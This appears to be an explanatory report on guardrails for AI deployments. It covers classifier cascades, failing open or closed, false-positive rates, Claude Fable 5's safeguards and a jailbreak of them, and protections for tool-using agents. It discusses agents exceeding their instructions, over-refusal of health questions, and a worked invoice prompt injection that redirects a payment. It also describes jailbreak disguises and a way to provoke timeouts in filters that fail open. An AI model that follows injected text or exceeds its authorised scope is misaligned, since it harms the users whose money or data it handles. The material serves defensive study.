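The final system uses over 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Part of this reduction came from a newer classifier model and faster software, which cut computing threefold without the cascade.

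Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured over a month on live traffic without blocking anyone, with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But when Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, the rebuilt version's refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new structure explains little of the drop. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless traffic refused may be lower.

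The evidence on security is encouraging but limited, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries are independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. No tester in over 1,700 hours found a jailbreak of the final system that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the reward programme did not find one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

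### Uber's 100-millisecond budget

A deployer without access to a model's activations has to make a separate guard model fast enough to check every message. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing agents. The guardrail checks each user message and each final response against a list of things the agent is supposed to do, and Uber wanted 90% of these checks to finish within 100 milliseconds.

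Models reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not meet that target consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open model on its own hardware. Four choices keep it fast:

- The model writes a single token, "allow" or "block".
- About 93% of the input consists of instructions and policy that every request shares, so the software processes that part once and reuses the result.
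- The system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the model.
- The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token.

In load tests on one processor, the guardrail's 90th-percentile latency stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds at every rate from 5 to 50 requests a second. The slowest 1% of calls took more than 77 milliseconds at the lowest rate, and more than 100 once traffic reached 30 requests a second. These times exclude the network, the rest of the application, and the wait for the agent to finish, since the guardrail checks complete responses.

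Because of the time limit, Uber chose a model that missed more attacks than a larger, slower one. In Uber's trials, the larger model let through 7% of a general set of attacks but took 150 milliseconds for a typical check. The chosen model let through 15% and took 95 milliseconds, before later improvements in serving. It approved at least 99% of legitimate requests, whereas the only faster candidate approved as few as 49%.

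Much of the guardrail's accuracy comes from the list of permitted tasks. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, a model with only a general description of the agent caught 57.3% of requests outside the agent's job. It caught 93.5% with a refined list of permitted tasks and 14.5% with only a list of prohibited tasks. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%.

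Uber's model returns no result when a prompt is too long, or when the check crashes or times out. The application needs a rule for these requests. If it blocks them, Uber's length limit alone could block more requests than the model's mistakes do.

### What happens when a check fails or times out

A system fails open if it lets traffic through when a check can't run, and fails closed if it stops the traffic. Two of the largest cloud companies run filters that fail open. According to Microsoft, if its filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply arrives with the usual success code, and the only sign that filtering was skipped is an error inside the reply with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that doesn't look for that message will treat the text as checked.

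Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the same policy for Model Armor, Google's guardrail service. If the service is unreachable or has an internal error, the request continues unscreened, even in "inspect and block" mode. Permission and quota problems still produce an error. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing tools, warns that a normal reply therefore does not prove that screening took place. It advises deployers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

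Several gateway products fail closed by default. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that returns an error if its server is unreachable, unless the deployer changes a setting. LangWatch, which sells a gateway and monitoring tools, replaces the model's response with an error when an output check is unavailable. When a verdict is missing, Cloudflare blocks the request if the deployer has set any category of harm to "block", but lets it through without evaluation if the categories are set only to "flag".

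By default, the guardrail that Fiddler, a monitoring company, supplies for LiteLLM's gateway blocks text when its server is unreachable but lets text through when a check times out inside a working server. A separate setting controls each case. A deployer who tests the guardrail only by disconnecting the server would see it fail closed and could wrongly conclude that it always does.

If a check is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the application handles a million requests a day, failing open lets about 1,000 requests a day through unscreened, most of them probably harmless. Failing closed rejects those requests instead, and a long guardrail outage becomes an outage of the whole application. But if the application fails open and very long or complicated prompts slow the check down, an attacker may be able to cause a timeout that lets a harmful request through.

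TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, offers three settings and suggests adopting them in order. The first only logs violations. The second blocks violations but lets traffic through if the guardrail itself fails. The third, for cases that require strict compliance, blocks traffic in both situations. A deployer can also vary the rule according to the possible damage. For example, a shop's assistant could answer a question about opening hours without a guardrail verdict, but hold a refund until the check has run or a member of staff has approved it.

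## How often do guardrails err?

Two rates describe how often a guardrail errs. Recall is the share of harmful messages it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Both depend on the flagging threshold and the messages in the test, so a rate measured on one kind of traffic may be far off for another.

### What a change of threshold costs

Suppose a shop tests a guardrail on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, with these invented results:

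| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 80 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful messages and adds 18 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches only 6 more and adds 60 false alarms, because the remaining harmful messages have scores close to those of ordinary messages.

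Comparing two guardrails fairly requires holding one kind of error constant. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a report on a new guard model, set every model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. The developers' own model then caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1%. The same test showed that F1, a popular score that combines recall (the share of harmful items caught) with the share of flags that are right, can mislead. A model called GLM had the second-highest F1 for judging responses, but at the 5% limit it caught only 48.3% of harmful responses, against 93.2% for the developers' model. Even 5% is a generous limit for a shop, since it means flagging one harmless message in 20.

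A good threshold can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes, which are checks that take little compute because they reuse a model's activations. In the worst case, updating the underlying model without changing the threshold raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

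The remedy is to collect fresh harmless prompts and choose a new threshold that only 1% of them exceed. This needs no new labels, but the sample must be clean. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a sample of 1,000, those ten can make up the entire 1% allowed above the threshold and push it above almost every other prompt's score. In the experiment, the probe then flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

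### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful. In most applications it is very low, which makes even a small false-positive rate important. Suppose that 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a check has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate:

- It catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages.
- It flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 1,000.

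The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is therefore:

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. For rare harms, reducing false alarms therefore makes flags far more trustworthy than catching the last few harmful messages would.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for easy traffic. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured 0.08% for one version of its probe on ordinary questions, including mathematics, programming and school science. The rate may be higher for a support assistant, because customers' messages are often angrier and less clear than exam questions.

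Tests usually contain a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic does, so precision, the share of flags that are right, looks better in tests than it would in use. Chu and colleagues report that 99.2% of TWGuard's flags were right on the Taiwanese prompts described earlier, one in five of which was unsafe. If one message in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. TWGuard made only one false alarm among 532 safe prompts, which is too few to measure the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 1.1%, or roughly 300 to 11,000 false alarms per million safe messages.

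The consequences depend on what the application does with a flag. If staff review each flagged message, they read about 12 messages for each harmful one they find. If the application blocks each flagged message, about 1,000 customers get no answer. A cascade, which runs a second check on flagged messages, can help. If the second check clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the harmful messages, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless messages remain, so 64% of the final flags are correct. For this to work, the two checks have to make different mistakes, as in Anthropic's system.

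### Alarming words and local language

Many false positives are harmless questions about alarming subjects. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) collected Chinese questions about law and regulation, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article. Before Chen trained it on such material, a small classifier flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (a false-positive rate of 35.71%) and missed 57 of 369 real violations. Another model, also not trained on such material, flagged 215 of the 238 legitimate questions.

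Chen then kept the alarming words and varied the phrases that mark a sentence as a question. The untrained classifier's risk score stayed above 0.88, which suggests it was responding mainly to vocabulary. Training on similar legal questions cut false alarms to one in 238, or 0.42%, and misses to six in 369.

The improvement did not carry over well to other material. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the best-trained version still flagged 279 of the 1,406 safe ones, or 19.84%. Chen's totals imply that it also missed 455 of the 694 unsafe ones, about two-thirds. The questions were originally multiple-choice, so they don't closely resemble customer messages. Even so, a guardrail with a 0.42% false-positive rate on one company's questions could be unusable at another.

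Local context can cause errors in both directions. Llama Guard 3 missed many unsafe Taiwanese prompts, as described earlier, while Qwen3Guard, an open guard model from China, raised false alarms. In its strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, it flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts, three times as many as in its looser mode. Eighteen of the 21 concerned politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, a request that Chu and colleagues considered ordinary civic discussion. TWGuard did better on these prompts, but its training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts.

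### What independent comparisons found

Developers usually test their own guardrails on material like their training data, so outside comparisons are valuable. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. One part of the test used 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests. Qwen3Guard's strict mode did best, catching 94.9% of the harmful requests without flagging any harmless ones. Some general-purpose models, prompted to act as guardrails, caught almost as many but took longer.

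The same strict mode flagged 3.9% of the safe Taiwanese prompts, so its lack of false positives here reflects how easy the harmless requests were. Zero false positives in 300 items is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. A test this small can rule out very poor guardrails, but it can't show that one is accurate enough for a busy service.

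Guardrails did much worse at detecting jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into the disguises that attackers use, such as role-play or coded text. The typical specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, and the typical general-purpose model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 81.9% of the disguised harmless requests. These error rates depend partly on what counts as an error. The testers labelled each request by its intent, whereas a specialised detector may be built to flag the disguise itself. A shop whose customers rarely send coded text might accept that behaviour, but a site for interactive fiction could not.

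Results for prompt injection were better. PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. However, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks that used pictures made of keyboard characters. Newer general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors without catching more attacks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while both caught about 77% of attacks.

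A single accuracy figure would hide many of these differences. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 items from seven existing collections, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1, a small general-purpose model, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo 2, another small model, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Their accuracy scores, 54% and 68%, do not show that the first would block most harmless items and the second would let most harmful ones through. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm in categories outside their documented coverage.

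Hu also found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their scores implied. A simple correction divides the log-odds, the quantity that σ turns into a probability, by a constant fitted on labelled examples. If the constant is 2, log-odds of 4 become 2 and a probability of 98% becomes 88%. The correction reduced the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but a deployer who uses a threshold of 0.9 has to choose a new one. Gabani (2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud work for *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* and found none that reported calibration.

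### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day, selected partners received Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The underlying model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or was refused.

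Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that are unlikely to do harm.

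At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers found much higher rates on particular subjects. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, used 120 exam questions from eight subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from three professional testing groups.

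| Tester | What the tester counted | Share that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a broad index of abilities | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Unsigned test | Exam questions | 36% (43 of 120) |
| Adiniaev and colleagues | Consumer-health questions | 48.6% (243 of 500) |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

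These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with biology or hacking, so the average over all sessions can be low even if questions about cancer trigger the safeguards almost every time. A deployer that runs a health service needs the rate for health questions, which the overall average would badly understate.

The health fallbacks resemble Chen's result on alarming words. Fable 5's safeguards triggered on 95% of questions containing "survive" and 90% of those containing "cancer", but on none about treatment. In the exam test, they blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject, although a difference that small could be chance. They blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security, perhaps because these tested knowledge and did not ask for an attack.

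Nearly all of these were false positives by an ordinary standard, but a false-positive rate always depends on who decides what counts as harmless. Many of them were not errors under Anthropic's own policy. The company later acknowledged that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

### The bypass, the suspension and the retuning

Researchers at Amazon bypassed the guardrails despite the wide margin. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed both models under export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch. The order required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models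 for everyone.

Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* confirms the models' suspension and return, but the assessment of the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting them back on sale.

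Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that questions remained about the tighter safeguards and how to assess future jailbreaks.

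In August, Anthropic loosened a different part of the system, its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses are exempt, produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. If the reduction applied evenly to Adiniaev and colleagues' 500 questions, fallbacks would drop from 243 to about 36.

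Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and risky research requests, but it did not publish a miss rate. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false positives but lets more harmful requests through, while a better classifier can reduce both errors. For Fable 5.1, a later version with stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This would require a classifier that separates harmful and harmless requests more accurately.

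### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test measures how a guardrail handles a list of prompts that someone wrote in advance. Real attackers can see that an attempt has failed, change the wording and try again. If a guardrail catches 95% of attempts and each new attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than this. In one partner's test, Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress in a brief first round of testing towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

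Adaptive testing can also provide evidence that a guardrail is strong. An outside reward programme produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, which suggests that finding one takes a lot of effort. Anthropic says it aims to make such attacks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. For most commercial guardrails, deployers have only fixed tests to go by. Waibl and colleagues' comparison, for instance, did not cover attacks that unfold over several messages or that a program refines against its target.

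### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over the Amazon report exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
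| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One or two prompts are enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. Anthropic says every model it tested could match the result of the Amazon bypass, so the capability gain would probably be zero.

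Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly. The same model behaviour would score zero today, because it is less dangerous now that every scanner detects Log4Shell.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. A technique that reveals only well-known flaws today might reveal new ones in other software. Testers would have to try it on many targets before they could trust a low score, but the draft's rule of stopping at zero capability gain gives them little reason to continue.

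The discoverability score also depends on secrecy. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it could become public overnight or an attacker could find it independently. Because the scores are added together, this temporary secrecy can offset a large capability gain unless reviewers choose to raise the level.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has a conflict of interest, since a low score can help keep the product on sale. Anthropic calls the framework an early draft and has invited criticism. It has also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. Outside testers would need similar access to check the capability score, because it depends on comparing the jailbroken model with everything else an attacker could use.

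## What changes when the model can use tools?

A model that only writes text does harm through what people read. A model with tools also writes tool calls, each naming a function and its arguments, which software carries out. "Pay £400 to the account ending 9032" contains nothing violent, private or off topic. It could be a routine payment or a theft, depending on who owns the account, and checking the wording can't establish that.

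How well a model behaves in its written answers doesn't reliably predict how well it behaves with tools. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on both. GPT-5.3 failed the paper's checks on written answers less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but it made unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%).

An agent keeps reading e-mails, files and web pages after the input check has approved the user's message. As with retrieved documents, any of these can contain a prompt injection that redirects the agent's remaining steps.

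### An invoice with a hidden instruction

A shop's bookkeeper types, "Please pay the March invoice from Harbour Paper." The invoice is for £400 and shows the supplier's usual account, ending 4417. It also contains a notice, in white text on the white page, that the bank details have changed to an account ending 9032, which belongs to an attacker.

1. The input check clears the bookkeeper's message, which is harmless.
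2. A tool extracts the invoice's text, including the white line, and returns it to the model.
3. The model treats the line as a correction and proposes a payment of £400 to the account ending 9032.
4. If nothing intervenes, the payment software sends the money.
5. The output check examines the reply, "I have paid Harbour Paper's March invoice", finds nothing wrong and releases it.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that reached the third step in an open-source banking assistant. A note on an invoice led the assistant to select the attacker as payee, and the test ended when the assistant asked the user to confirm. The paper counts the attack as unsuccessful because no money had moved. But the assistant asked for confirmation because of an instruction in the system prompt, and the attacker's note had not tried to override that instruction.

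Several checks can run between the third and fourth steps:

| Check | Does it stop the £400 payment? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Yes, along with every genuine payment | The assistant changes nothing itself |
| List of permitted tools | No, because the job requires the payment tool | Tools off the list never run |
| Limit of £500 per payment | No | No single payment exceeds £500 |
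| Payee must match the supplier record | Yes | Money goes only to accounts on record |
| Tracking where data came from | Yes, if a rule covers the payee's account | Untrusted data can't set the payee without approval |
| Human approval | Only if the person notices the new account | Nothing runs until someone agrees |
| A model that judges the call | Perhaps | Nothing |

These guarantees hold only if code outside the model enforces the rule on every route to the bank.

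### Rules in ordinary code

Read-only access is the simplest protection, but it may not be enough if another program acts on the model's output. *A2AS* (2025) describes companies that use an assistant to extract payment details from invoices and then schedule payments from its output. If the payment program pays whatever account the assistant extracts, an attacker who manipulates the extraction still gets the money.

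The check that stops our payment relies on the supplier record, and the list of permitted tools keeps that record reliable by leaving out the tool for editing it. If the assistant could also edit supplier records, the hidden text could include instructions to change the record first and pay afterwards.

Comparing the payee with the record catches a wrong number whatever caused it, including a misread digit or a change made by a relay, an outside intermediary that forwards model traffic. But it also blocks new suppliers and genuine changes of bank details until someone verifies them. That person should call a phone number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

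### What a proof can cover

A limit on each payment is easy to evade by splitting a large sum into small ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, address this by keeping a running total. Their system translates each proposed action into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. People write the safety rules, called axioms, in advance. In one example, the agent can transfer at most 500 a day. If *o* is the total sent so far and *a* is the new amount, a transfer runs only if:

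o + a ≤ 500

Three transfers of 200 would bring the total to 200, 400 and then 600, so the solver rejects the third. A second axiom requires a privilege level of at least 10 to raise the limit, so the agent, which has level 1, can't raise it.

The theorem is that every state the system can reach satisfies the axioms. The proof is by induction. The starting state satisfies the axioms. At each later step, if the solver finds a contradiction, the action doesn't run, so the state doesn't change. If it finds none, the new state also satisfies the axioms.

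This depends on three conditions. First, the formula must describe the real action accurately, including all its side effects. Second, the agent must be unable to alter the axioms or the recorded state. Third, every action must pass through the solver. The first condition is the hardest to meet. For example, if a formula leaves a value unspecified, the solver may find a safe value that makes the formula consistent while the real action uses a dangerous one.

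Even if all three conditions hold, our £400 payment passes, because neither axiom mentions the payee. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system proves only that no action breaks a written axiom, not that behaviour is safe. The proof would cover our attack if an axiom required the account to match the supplier record. In a few small tests built to illustrate the method, the system stopped every attack without blocking legitimate work, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision.

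### Tracking where data came from

Another approach labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels through each step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. The bookkeeper's request is trusted but the invoice is not, so a rule that only trusted data can set a payee would stop the payment to the account ending 9032.

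The rule would also stop a payment to the genuine account if the assistant had copied the account number from the invoice. To complete the task, the assistant must take the number from the supplier record, which the shop controls.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that such systems guarantee that every tool call either satisfies the policy or is blocked, possibly until a person approves it, provided the labels and policies are correct. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With the policy checks turned off, it let practical attacks through, as did every other design in the comparison.

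A related design, CaMeL, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the documents. Text hidden in a document therefore can't add a second payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that hidden text can still change a value in the planned payment, so the payee needs its own rule.

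Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when agents work together. In their test, one agent copied database text into its instructions to a second agent, which treated all the instructions as a trusted request. An injection in the database made the second agent e-mail job applicants' details to an outsider, even though both agents used CaMeL. Across a benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it on each agent, and never when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

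Kolluri and colleagues report that strict tracking has reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. One reason is that an agent that has read untrusted data may be unable to take any further action that requires trust, a problem *APPA* (2026) aims to address. Kolluri and colleagues' design lets a person approve the data once instead of approving each action. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the person makes one decision instead of ten, but a careless approval would also allow any eleventh task hidden in the e-mail.

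Looser versions block less work but give up the guarantee. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against the sources an agent's arguments normally come from, and uses a language model for unclear cases. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. It is not designed to resolve ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

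### How carefully do people approve?

Many agents ask a person before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

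Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily help them block unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked for.

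The content of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Our bookkeeper could easily approve "Pay £400 to the account ending 9032?" Adding "Previous payments to this supplier went to the account ending 4417" would give the bookkeeper a reason to stop.

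### A model that judges each action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative to constant permission prompts, in which a classifier judges the agent's proposed actions. Tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, run without review. The classifier reviews all other calls in two stages, and the second reasons about the calls that the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent. The agent can usually try another way, so a wrong block usually does little harm.

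The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It did better in the experiment with paid testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

An independent test produced much worse results on less obvious cases. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. The agents' permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions.

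Most of these misses happened because the checkers hadn't been given the relevant limits. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool result had stated the limit that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Without the limits, stronger models and more context didn't reliably help. Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

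Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. This keeps injected text away from the classifier, and a separate probe screens the results for hostile instructions. In our example, the classifier would therefore receive a request to pay Harbour Paper and a call containing an account number, but nothing showing whether the account belongs to Harbour Paper. Giving it the supplier record and a rule about payees would help, but ordinary code can compare the account number with the record without a model's error rate.

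### Does repairing a bad action help?

RAIL Guard, the system that Verma and colleagues built, also uses a model to judge tool calls, and it can return a blocked call to the agent with an explanation so that the agent revises its plan. They ran 400 scenarios on four models under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Unsafe tool calls | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | – |
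| Check of the text only | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Check of each action before it runs | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Check of each action, plus repair | 7.1% | 1.7% |

Checking actions reduced unsafe calls by about a quarter without reducing the number of tasks completed, but most unsafe calls still ran. The further gain from repair could be due to chance, as could the overall difference between checking actions and checking text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check did better (2.4% unsafe calls, against 6.8% with the action check), because when that model refused in writing, it usually didn't call the tool either.

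None of the 31 attempts to repair a plan led the agent to another unsafe tool, although with so few attempts the true rate could still be around 10%. Repairing written answers was riskier. Verma and colleagues returned 426 answers that had scored below their threshold to the models that wrote them, with feedback. After up to three rounds, 169 still failed, and 21 of those had become worse, about 5% of all the answers sent for repair. A separate safety-tuned model brought 96.9% of the answers above the threshold, but their average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale.

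## How does a router choose a model, and does it help?

Choosing a model for each request can help because expensive models are not better at everything. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 models, including GPT-5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, and Qwen3-235B, an open model that cost $0.60. GPT-5 had the higher average score, but Qwen answered more of the short factual questions correctly (54% against 48%).

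### From fixed rules to cascades

The simplest router is a fixed rule. Atlassian, for example, matches models to features in advance. A shop could use a cheap model for product descriptions and a stronger one for refund disputes. The rule costs nothing to run, but it sends every request of one type to the same model, however hard the request is.

When customers type freely, the application first has to work out what type of request it has received, a step called intent classification. Yelp's support bot uses it to choose a workflow, and a router can use it to choose a model.

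A more fine-grained method estimates each model's chance of answering a particular query correctly. The developers run every model on thousands of questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right. They train a predictor on these records, and the router uses it to score each model on new queries. Some of these routers compare only two models. RouteLLM, for example, estimates the chance that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and calls the strong model if that chance exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default).

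Nearest-neighbour routers use the same records without training a predictor. They convert the query into a vector, find the most similar past queries and count how often each model got them right. For example, if a customer asks how to return a faulty kettle and the cheap model answered 18 of the 20 most similar questions correctly, the router estimates its chance of success at 90%. A related method, Avengers, sorts past queries into 64 clusters in advance and records which models did best in each.

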